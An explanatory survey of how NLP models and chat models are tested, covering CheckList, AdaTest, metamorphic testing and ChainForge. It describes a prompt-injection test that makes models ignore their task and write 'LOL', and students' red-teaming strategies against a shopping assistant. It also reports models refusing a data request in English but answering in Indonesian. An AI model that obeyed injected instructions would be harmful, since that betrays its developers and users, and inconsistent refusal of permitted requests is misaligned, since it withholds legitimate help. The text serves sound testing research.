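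Invariance and directional tests don't require the correct label of the original input, so testers can run them on unlabelled tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored small changes in the model's probability. In an invariance test, for instance, they counted a changed prediction as a failure only if the probability had also moved by more than 0.1.

In November 2019 they tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models that had learned from film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

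| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

All five systems are now out of date, but the contrast with ordinary test data is still useful. BERT scored 91.5% on the film-review test sentences that contained some form of negation, but failed 84.8% of the time when the negation came at the end. The negation examples in a benchmark can therefore be mostly easy ones.

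A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the services aren't unfair enough to fail a very simple test, not that they are fair.

### Counting the cases in a template

CheckList users can write a sentence with slots, called a template, and a list of words for each slot. The program then produces every combination. A small template for negation might be "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}", with these lists:

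- negation: "didn't", "can't say I"
- verb: "love", "like", "enjoy"
- thing: "food", "flight", "service", "seat"

Multiplying the lengths of the lists gives the number of cases, here 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. They range from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I enjoy the seat", and all should be negative. To lengthen a list, the user can blank out a word and have a language model suggest others. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative.

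The number of test cases grows quickly as templates get longer. One template in *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) produces sentences like "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight". Its six lists have 3, 2, 2, 8, 3 and 3 entries, which makes 864 cases.

Those 864 cases all share one sentence structure, so they are not 864 separate pieces of evidence. The failure rate also depends on the tester's lists. Suppose a model handles "didn't" but fails whenever the sentence contains "can't say I". It then fails 12 of the 24 cases in the small template, or 50%. If the tester adds "don't", which the model handles, the same model fails 12 of 36, or 33%. The count supports the claim that the model fails on "can't say I" with every verb and noun tried, but not the claim that it fails on a third of negated sentences, because the tester didn't draw the cases from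 sentences that people actually write.

Templates are better suited to comparisons that change only one slot. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a question-answering version of BERT on contexts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed. The model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time when the woman was the secretary, and wrongly picked the woman 60.5% of the time when the man was. The sentence structure was the same throughout, so difficulty with negation alone can't explain the reversal.

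Xing and colleagues estimate that it takes about an hour to write five to seven good templates covering one or two capabilities. Their system has a language model write the templates, and several models vote on whether each label is right. This saves labour, but if the voting models share a weakness with the target model, the vote can reject a correct label and hide the failure.

### What CheckList's users found

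Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. The team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to build about 20. Some were new to the researchers too, such as tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied criticism like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them.

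The paper doesn't report how many bugs there were. The researchers also helped write the code, and they didn't compare the session with five hours of the team's usual testing. But the session does show that a well-tested commercial model still had failures its owners could find in an afternoon.

A second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. A third of them got no guidance, a third got CheckList's list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the template tools. These are the averages per person:

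| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities, which takes almost no effort to provide. Templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. The extra cases may still have made people more confident in what they had found. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

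### Negation in 895 inference items

With templates, the tester chooses the wording. Wu and colleagues instead used Polyjuice, their generator of altered sentences, to look for patterns in how a RoBERTa-based inference model handled negation. They began with the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window". The correct answer is neutral, whether or not the hypothesis is negated. The model correctly answered "neutral" for "This woman is not looking out the window", but it answered "contradiction" for "This woman isn't looking out the window" and "No woman is looking out the window".

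A larger test found little difference between "not" and "n't", although this sentence alone might suggest that the model has a problem only with "n't". Wu and colleagues generated negated versions of hypotheses from 895 items that the model had correctly judged neutral. A program then grouped the edits by which words had changed, favouring patterns that covered many different sentences. The model switched to "contradiction" after about 43% of the edits that added "not" and about 43% of those that added "n't", with more than 400 edits in each group. When the edit replaced a determiner, such as "the" or "a", with "no", the model switched in 92.8% of 180 cases.

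So the difference between "not" and "n't" was not a general pattern, although the model may treat them differently in particular sentences. "No" had a much more widespread effect. But these percentages measure how often predictions changed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may be correct.

The exact negation of a neutral hypothesis is always neutral, because a premise that leaves open whether a statement is true also leaves open whether it is false. However, adding a negative word doesn't always produce an exact negation. Given the premise "Two children in the class are singing", the hypothesis "Every child in the class is singing" is neutral, since the others may be singing too. Replacing "every" with "no" gives "No child in the class is singing", which the premise contradicts. The same can happen with "not". "The woman is holding a baby and is smiling" is neutral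 given the premise about the window, but "The woman is not holding a baby and is smiling" contradicts it.

The 92.8% is therefore an upper limit on the model's failure rate for those 180 edits if the only error of interest is wrongly answering "contradiction". A tester would have to label the edited items, or a random sample of them, to find the actual rate. The gap between 43% and 92.8% is also not entirely due to the choice of word, because Polyjuice applied the two kinds of edit to different sets of hypotheses. Applying both to the same hypotheses would be a fairer comparison.

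The result for "no" led Wu and colleagues to look at other words in the same position, including numbers. They took hypotheses that followed from the premise and changed the number in each, such as changing "Two women are at a bar" to "Three women are at a bar". They expected the model to change its answer every time, but it did so in only 64.7% of cases. When the premise didn't state the number, the share fell to 30.2%. For example, the model accepted that "three kids" were looking in a store window when the premise mentioned a boy and a girl. This suggests the model was matching number words rather than counting.

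### Programs that propose the pattern

In all these examples, a person had to suspect something first. Slice discovery programs instead start from a model's errors and look for groups of similar ones, usually by clustering numerical representations of the inputs. A person then has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with GPT-5. They asked it whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered "Montreal", although London is. They wondered whether the model associates cold places with the north. A program could then propose a similar case for a person to confirm, such as which way to go from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. GPT-5 answered "South", which is also wrong. Two errors only hint at a pattern, and both questions were chosen because they fit the theory.

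Their experiments used comments from a toxicity dataset and representations from Llama 3.1. The program learned to recognise one slice with 85.8% accuracy from 250 of the 12,504 available labels, by first requesting labels for the comments it classified with the least confidence. People had already defined the slices, so the experiments tested how few labels a program needs to learn a known category, not whether it can find an unknown one.

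*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery leads people to correct conclusions. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs, so the results may not carry over to text. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images and wrote hypotheses about where the model did badly, such as on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each hypothesis, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general.

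Of the 136 hypotheses with enough matching images to check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups from a program called Domino, 49% for groups from another called PlaneSpot and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

Groups that made sense to people were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a person's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the programs look for errors, they may pick out the failures from a category that the model usually handles well. Errudite's query for distracted answers had the same problem, since it matched only errors. People also interpreted the groups differently. All three people who saw the same group gave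 the same explanation only 25% of the time.

These results are a caution for newer language-model tools such as *ProbeLLM* (2026), which clusters a model's failures and writes a description of each cluster. One of its human checks tests whether a cluster is coherent by mixing four of its failures with one from elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest also collecting new inputs that fit the description, including ones the model may get right, and measuring the failure rate on them.

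### Metamorphic testing

Many inputs have no recorded correct answer. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed for ordinary software in 1998, works without one by checking whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7. CheckList's invariance and directional tests apply this idea to language. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 mostly recent studies that combine the method with language models.

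The expected connection is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

which means that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be too. For example, if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, then $f(x_2)$ should equal $f(x_1)$. They collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests, with a range from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

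The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine failures. The other 38% were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the software behind the study, reports false-alarm rates of 0% to 70% for individual combinations of relation and task. In earlier studies of language software, the rates ranged from 0% to 57%.

The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. In one test, a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people could read. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For example, a model may describe Charles II first as the son of Charles I and then as his successor, and both are correct. Some relations also hold for one kind of output but not another. Replacing "great" with "superb" should leave a positive label unchanged, but it may correctly raise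 a sentiment score.

Cho and colleagues inspected up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common violations were there. The 62% therefore doesn't describe the violations as a whole, so multiplying it by 18% doesn't show that the models failed about 11% of the tests.

Repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms either. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 28% recurred every time. Among the violations they had inspected, the rate was 21% for genuine failures and 23% for false alarms. A false alarm can recur because its cause, such as an unreadable misspelling, is still in the input on every run.

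The method also misses errors. The datasets happened to include correct answers, so the researchers could check the original outputs. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. In about 10%, the answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation. The relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. They also flagged about 11% of tests in which the original answer was right. The model may have failed on the edited input in those tests, but the researchers could not check this with the existing labels.

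Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends that developers choose five to ten relations and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes. An increase in violations can then be a useful warning, even if many of them are false alarms. The number of false alarms caused by bad edits should stay fairly stable, since the edited inputs are the same each time. But the number caused by comparing outputs may change, because a new model can word its answers differently without being less accurate. Developers would have to read some of the new violations to tell whether they are real failures.

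## Tests proposed by a language model and chosen by a person

A CheckList user has to write the templates, and someone has to choose the relation for a metamorphic test beforehand. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave most of this writing to a language model. In their free program, AdaTest, the language model proposes tests, the program runs them on the target model, and a person reads the most likely failures and keeps the valid ones. The language model then uses those tests as examples for its next batch of proposals, so the search moves towards inputs that the person considers fair and the target model gets wrong.

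### One round of AdaTest

As in CheckList, a test pairs an input with an expectation, such as a label that the target model should not give. Each test also has a failure score, such as the target model's confidence in that label. The user organizes the tests into topics and subtopics, like folders.

One round goes as follows:

1. The user opens a topic, such as negated praise, that already holds a few tests. The target model may pass all of them.
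2. AdaTest picks seven tests from the topic and writes them as a list. The ones with the highest failure scores come last, because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what a language model writes next.
3. The language model (GPT-3 in these studies) continues the list with one new test. AdaTest repeats this until it has 25 to 150 proposals.
4. AdaTest runs the target model on every proposal and ranks the proposals by failure score.
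5. The user reads the top few, adds the valid ones to the topic or to a new subtopic, and ignores the rest.
6. The next round draws its seven examples from the enlarged topic.

AdaTest picks seven tests for each prompt by score, but it adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random with a probability of 25%, and marks down any test that closely resembles one it has already picked. Without these steps, one striking early failure would appear in every prompt and the proposals would all resemble it. AdaTest also has the model generate one new test at a time, because the items in a long generated list tend to converge on one theme.

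The person's main job is to reject tests whose expected answer is wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried AdaTest on Microsoft's sentiment service, using statements about people's identity that should not be labelled negative. The service labelled one proposed statement, "I am a racial minority", as negative, which was a real failure. Another proposal, "I am tired of being silenced", is a complaint, so "negative" is the right label and the test is invalid, though a program working alone would have counted it as a failure.

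The language model can therefore make many mistakes, as long as a reasonable share of the top proposals are valid. But ranking by failure score also pushes invalid tests towards the top, because the target model fails a test with a wrong expectation when it answers correctly. Users are likely to read more of these invalid tests when the target model is better.

### How the failure scores climb

In one published run, a user was looking for complaints that the sentiment service would mistake for praise. The user accepted these suggestions one after another:

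| Test | Result | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | Pass | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | Pass | 0.28 |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Fail | 0.60 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Fail | 0.94 |

The service handled the first sentence perfectly, and the second still passed. A tester who tried only those two might have stopped there. The rise to 0.28 made AdaTest more likely to include the second sentence in its next prompt, and the proposals moved further in the same direction.

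The run leads to a failure but doesn't show what caused it. The last sentence differs from the first in its opening, its subject and the word "very", and the food changes at every step. To find out which difference matters, the tester would have to go back to changing one thing at a time, for example by trying "The eggs were not very good" and "I didn't think the eggs were good".

### Ten experts with eight minutes per task

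Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2's sentence completions. For each task, they got one topic and four sample tests that the model passed, and had eight minutes to find as many failures as possible with one of the two tools. The order of the tools was random. CheckList normally runs in code, so the researchers built it a web interface like AdaTest's that showed the model's scores immediately.

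The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and the advantage held for every topic. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test. Some of the failures were in topics where the published CheckList tests had revealed almost no failures.

Participants also tried more kinds of variation when they didn't have to write the sentences themselves, including one that few people would think to write a template for. The service correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the sentence continued with "I am sure I can find a better place".

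The researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. But a run like the one about the eggs can still produce many different sentences that fail for the same reason, so five times as many failures doesn't necessarily mean five times as many bugs. Eight minutes is also a short time to write and fill a template, so CheckList users might catch up somewhat in a longer session.

### Testers without a technical background

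The second study involved 24 people in the United States with no background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective, a toxicity classifier for moderating online comments, by looking for political opinions it wrongly marked as toxic. They had to write only statements they would feel comfortable posting. For opinions from the other side, they had to imagine what a reasonable opponent would post.

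For each side's opinions, participants first spent five minutes with an interface that updated the classifier's score at every keystroke. This interface was an improved version of the one in Dynabench, a platform on which people write adversarial examples. Participants then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found about ten times as many failures per minute as with the first interface.

Because AdaTest always came second, some of this gain may be due to practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated how much by comparing how people did with the live-typing interface on their first and second topics. The rate was 2.5 times as high on the second. They call this a loose upper bound on the effect of learning, which is probably right, since people had also spent ten minutes with AdaTest before the second topic. If practice accounted for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest would still have made people about four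 times as fast.

Six more people then judged whether they, as members of the relevant political side, might appropriately post each statement. They approved statements by testers from their own side about twice as often as statements by testers who were pretending to belong to it. AdaTest had given suggestions to both kinds of tester, so its suggestions did not make up for being outside the group. When the expected answer depends on what members of a group would really say, a tester from outside the group can collect many "failures" that don't affect any of them.

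### Repairing the model and testing it again

AdaTest also has an outer loop for repairs. The user trains the target model further on the tests it failed, then runs the testing loop again to see what has changed. Retesting matters because a repair can easily teach the model a new shortcut.

In one example, a sentiment model labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. Further training on such statements fixed this, but the model then labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too. Every immigration sentence in the new training data had been neutral, so the easiest rule to learn was that all such sentences are neutral. The next round of testing revealed the problem, and the user added negative statements about immigration.

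To measure the effect, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired two versions of RoBERTa, one for duplicate questions and one for sentiment, on six topics each. They ran the loop until new failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds per topic for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced an average of 42 and 56 tests. For comparison, they trained other copies on 50 CheckList examples per topic. They then checked all the models on ordinary test data and on two harder datasets. PAWS contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and DynaSent is a collection of difficult sentiment examples. These are the accuracies in percent:

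| | Before repair | After CheckList data | After AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Scores on the ordinary data barely changed. On PAWS, the CheckList examples made the model much worse, while the AdaTest examples improved it to 53.8%, which is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

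In one example of how the damage can occur, a topic contained pairs of duplicate questions, such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable". After training on these, the model also accepted as duplicates pairs with "more" on both sides, such as "more patient" and "more irritable", and pairs of unrelated words, such as "more British" and "less American". It had apparently learned to match the form of the questions and ignore their meaning.

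The AdaTest examples were also more varied than sentences from a template, and this variety, rather than the repeated testing, might explain the difference. To check, Ribeiro and Lundberg trained models on only the first round of AdaTest examples. These models also tended to fail on topics they had previously passed, so the later rounds seem to have mattered.

A team at a large software company tried the loop on a model that picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found many bugs they hadn't known about, including some they thought they had fixed. One of them then spent about three hours repairing the model. Training on passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week" helped the model recognise more tasks but also made it wrongly flag statements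 like "the event will be attended by the dean", which the next round corrected. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of tasks it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was originally 51.4 and 54.4 on two new datasets. It was 65.6 and 66.0 with the team's earlier GPT-3 data and 77.3 and 76.5 with the AdaTest data.

Developers who build on a general-purpose model usually change its prompt instead of retraining it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a comparable loop for these developers, in which the set of test cases grows as they refine the prompt.

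### Bugs that the repairs left behind

Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, went back to the six duplicate-question topics that AdaTest had "fixed" and searched them in another way. Their method, CoDev, trains a small local model $\hat f_i$ on examples from topic $i$ alone. GPT-3 writes new examples, and CoDev favours those with a large disagreement

$$\big|\hat f(x) - \hat f_i(x)\big|$$

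where $\hat f$ is the full model that the user wants to repair. If the two models give different labels, at least one is wrong, so the user's label will correct one or the other. The user repeats this until the models agree.

Starting from AdaTest's data, CoDev soon found about five kinds of bug in each topic, with many failures of each kind. One topic covered pairs in which "a positive person" matches "a person who is not negative". The repaired model wrongly treated a question about becoming "a mysterious person" as the same as one about becoming "someone with no mystery". It also failed to match "a blind person" with "someone who has lost his (physical) vision".

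Repairs to different topics could also interfere with each other. Khani and Ribeiro trained one model on a single topic and another on that topic plus a second one, then labelled 50 sentences from the first topic on which the two models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, adding the second topic made 24 right answers wrong and corrected two wrong ones. With CoDev's data, it made seven right answers wrong and corrected five. These counts don't measure overall failure rates, because the sentences were drawn only from those on which the models disagreed. For another pair of topics, adding the second topic with AdaTest's data made 18 right answers wrong and corrected 18 wrong ones.

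These results seem to conflict with the first study, in which AdaTest's repairs seldom broke other topics. But that study used CheckList's template sentences and counted a topic as broken only if its failure rate rose above 20%, so it would have missed smaller changes and failures on other kinds of sentence. Ribeiro and Lundberg also stopped when failures became hard to find, and how hard they are to find depends on the search as well as on the model.

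CoDev's stopping rule can fail because the two models can agree on a wrong answer. To help catch such errors, CoDev sometimes shows the user examples on which the models agree. In a pilot, four users each worked through five to seven rounds, and the remaining disagreements were increasingly about sentences that the users themselves couldn't label. At that point, someone has to decide what the model should do before more testing can help.

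### AdaTest++: asking for tests in plain English

An AdaTest user steers the language model only by example. Someone who wants sarcastic film reviews has to write a few first, and can't be sure which feature of the examples the model will pick up. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, made four additions:

- The user can type a free request, such as "Write sentences about friendship".
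- Five editable prompt templates offer ready-made ways to ask. One requests tests of a certain style that refer to a certain subject. Another has the language model fill a gap in a sentence, as in "The employee gives their best effort but", followed by a mild criticism.
- A tree of topics stays on the screen, with the number of passed and failed tests in each.
- A "not sure" button sits beside "pass" and "fail" and sends the test to a separate folder for later.

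The researchers based the templates on sessions with six specialists in the harms of algorithms. The specialists mostly either drew on known weaknesses, such as negation, or found one failure and guessed at its cause. One saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would make the same mistake whenever a sentence began with good news and ended with bad.

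Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, starting from 13 topics such as age and religion, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. One participant requested sentences that explain a situation and mention a person's criminal history, which yielded eight failures. Another found that the bot replied that there was no scientific proof when asked for proof that the Earth is round.

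Rastogi and colleagues report an average of 0.83 failures found per minute. They put the rates in earlier studies at 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest, whose users had an easier job because they began with a narrow topic and sample tests. No control group used the original AdaTest on the new tasks, so the study can't show whether the additions made people faster. The researchers call for quantitative studies of each addition.

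The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment service and 64% of those for the bot. These shares show how much participants relied on the model, but not how many failures they would have found without it, because they weren't writing their own tests while they read its suggestions. The counts also depend on what each participant considered a failure. Participants were supposed to count the bot's answer as a failure if it was very likely false, yet the reported failures include its answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead".

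Some of these difficulties appeared in the cases that participants marked "not sure", including when the sentiment service labelled "She is an illegal immigrant" as negative and when the bot leaned towards the iPhone in a comparison with Android phones. In such cases the task description is often incomplete, and the developer has to complete it before anyone can say whether the model failed.

Free-form requests also made it easy to look only for confirming evidence. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether just mentioning the group affected the label. Two others, who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic, didn't save the problems it got right. Errudite's query for distracted answers had the same weakness because it matched only errors.

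### Whether suggestions narrow the search

A language model that proposes tests may lead people to ideas they wouldn't have had, or keep them near the ideas it offers. In AdaTest's case studies, suggestions widened one person's search. A bilingual speaker with no technical background spent 20 minutes looking for English-to-Portuguese translations that got someone's gender wrong, partly with AdaTest and partly with a live-typing interface. Without suggestions, the person combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and found four failures. With AdaTest, the person found 32 failures, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

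But AdaTest starts each round from earlier failures, which favours digging in one place. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, tested a remedy called Weaver, which suggests subjects to test before anyone writes a sentence. From a starting term such as "online toxicity", a language model lists related concepts by answering 25 kinds of question about its types, causes, locations and so on. Weaver then shows a small set $G'$ of $k$ concepts, ten at first, chosen from the full set $G$ to maximise

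$$w_E(G') + \alpha\, w_V(G')$$

where $w_E$ adds up how different the chosen concepts are from one another, $w_V$ adds up how relevant they are to the starting term, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could tell which side a text takes on feminism or climate change. They had AdaTest's suggestions for both subjects and also had Weaver for one of them. With Weaver, they picked out 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more groups of related concepts. With AdaTest alone, they increasingly returned to groups they had already covered.

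Although Weaver widened the search, participants found about 0.44 failures per minute with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect that Weaver's users would find more failures in a longer session, once the others ran out of ideas, but the study was too short to show this. Choosing concepts from a list is also easier than inventing them, so the wider search may partly reflect less effort rather than more insight. Weaver also steered what people explored. Its users rarely considered women in science and technology, a subject that came up more often without it.

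Later tools try to show testers what they have missed. Amplio, the tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), looks for regions of a test set that contain few or no examples and helps the user fill them. Eighteen professional red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, used it to write varied safety tests. *Vipera* (2025), a tool for testing image generators, combines suggested prompts and criteria with an interactive chart of what the images contain. A study with 20 general testers and four experts found that the two complemented each other.

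A suggestion can be useful even if the tester doesn't adopt it. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners invented characters, and a language model rewrote prompts as if each character had written them. Several practitioners said the suggestions led them to ideas of their own or helped when they were stuck. But all 11 had already practised with two other methods, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice.

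*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these recent studies, compared students' attempts to make a shopping assistant fail with and without AI help. Each of the 71 students worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with help, and about half started with the help. The AI suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures in the replies and drafted a report. The average share of attempts that succeeded was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

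Students also used more strategies with help, averaging 3.3 compared with 2.5. Examples include claiming a professional qualification and building a false statement into a question. Even without help, the students as a group had tried every strategy on the researchers' list. The suggestions spread the strategies among more students, raising the median number of students who used each strategy from 10 to 21.5.

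That result provides little evidence about narrowing across the group. The group's coverage was already complete and could not grow, and counting strategies doesn't measure whether the messages within each one became more alike. Six students described being anchored by the suggestions. One said that "after using a few AI prompts, I started to write my own prompts" in a similar style. The shopping assistant and the program that suggested the messages also both ran on models from the Gemini 2.5 family, so they may have shared blind spots. The same concern applies to AdaTest++, where GPT-3 wrote questions for a bot built on GPT-3.

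The increase in successes is also uncertain because the students judged their own attempts, and with help they saw the program's assessment first. The program flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts. The students counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they didn't simply accept its assessment, but their category for the failure matched the program's in 96% of the flagged attempts. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when help was available and 4.4% when it was not, perhaps because the students had learned from the suggestions or become more inclined to see a failure. Park and colleagues propose that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

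The same data could also test for anchoring. Of the 71 students, 35 worked alone before they saw any suggestions and 36 worked alone afterwards. If suggestions narrow people's thinking, the messages the second group wrote alone should be more alike than those the first group wrote alone.

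## Probing chat models and agents

A tester probing a classifier can see at once whether an edit has changed the label. A chat model's answers are long and variable, with no single score to compare, so the tester has to decide what to look for, such as whether the model refuses a request, and then judge many answers by the same standard.

### How many answers to compare

Suppose a tester describes a job offer and asks a chat model whether to accept it. In ten runs, the answer is yes six times. The tester changes the applicant's age from 30 to 55, and in ten more runs the answer is yes eight times. The standard error, which measures how much a gap between two shares typically varies by chance, is

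$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n$ is the number of runs of each prompt. Here it is the square root of (0.24 + 0.16)/10, which is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The gap is also 20 points, so it is only one standard error. If age made no difference and the model answered yes 70% of the time in both cases, two batches of ten would still differ by at least two answers about 46% of the time.

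If 100 runs of each prompt give the same shares, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the gap is more than three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. If the true shares are 60% and 70%, the gap equals two standard errors at about 180 runs of each prompt.

Interactive probing makes the problem worse because people try many edits. If 20 edits have no effect, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to. The tester should therefore rerun a promising edit and count only the new answers. Even then, the result applies to only one job offer. To find out whether age matters in general, the tester has to make the same edit to many different offers.

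### ChainForge: a grid of prompts and models

Collecting hundreds of answers normally requires some programming. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *ChainForge*, introduced a free program that does it through a visual interface. In their main example, a developer is building a writing assistant with three buttons, which expand, shorten or rewrite the user's text. The developer worries about prompt injection, in which the text contains an instruction that the model follows instead of the developer's. The test goes as follows:

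1. The developer writes a prompt with two slots, one for the command and one for the user's text.
2. The developer fills the first slot with the three commands and the second with four attacks, each meant to make the model ignore its task and write "LOL".
3. ChainForge sends every combination to four models and collects three responses to each.
4. A short piece of code checks whether each response starts with "LOL".
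5. A chart shows how often the attacks succeeded against each model.

Without chat histories, the number of responses is

$$P \times M \times N$$

for $P$ prompts, $M$ models and $N$ responses per prompt. Here that is 12 × 4 × 3 = 144. GPT-4 resisted best, with GPT-3.5 not far behind, though both were versions from March 2023.

Each model's 36 responses cover only four attacks, and three responses per combination are too few to compare two models on a particular attack. The check is also crude, because a model that wrote a polite sentence before "LOL" would pass. A tester would notice such a case by reading the responses side by side in ChainForge.

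Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use ChainForge for 75 minutes each. In one task, everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which had rewritten blunt emails in a more professional tone. Eight people preferred PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. The participants noticed similar features but valued them differently. One praised PaLM 2 for writing long emails, and another rejected it for the same reason. Seeing outputs side by side doesn't settle which is better, so testers have to agree on a standard first.

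The participants then explored their own questions. A graduate student from Indonesia asked several models, in English and in Indonesian, what share of Indonesian students go to university. GPT-3.5 gave different figures in the two languages. When she asked for data from Indonesia's statistics agency, GPT-3.5 and Claude refused in English but supplied figures in Indonesian. The session ended before she could test this pattern with more questions.

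About half the participants never moved beyond this kind of exploration. One, a self-rated expert programmer, built a template, an automatic check and a chart, then sent only one prompt through them. ChainForge makes a large test easy to run, but the user still has to think of what to vary. Arawjo and colleagues suggest that ready-made prompt templates like those in AdaTest++ could help.

They also interviewed eight people who had already used ChainForge or its code in their work. One had tested whether language models could clean up a column of data and concluded that they weren't reliable enough. Several used ChainForge to prototype data processing, which its designers had not expected. People who found it useless were unlikely to be interviewed, and neither study compared it with another tool.

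### LLM Comparator: summarising the differences

A simple check for "LOL" is no help if the question is which of two answers gives better advice. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, describe how developers at Google compare a new model with an older one on hundreds or thousands of prompts:

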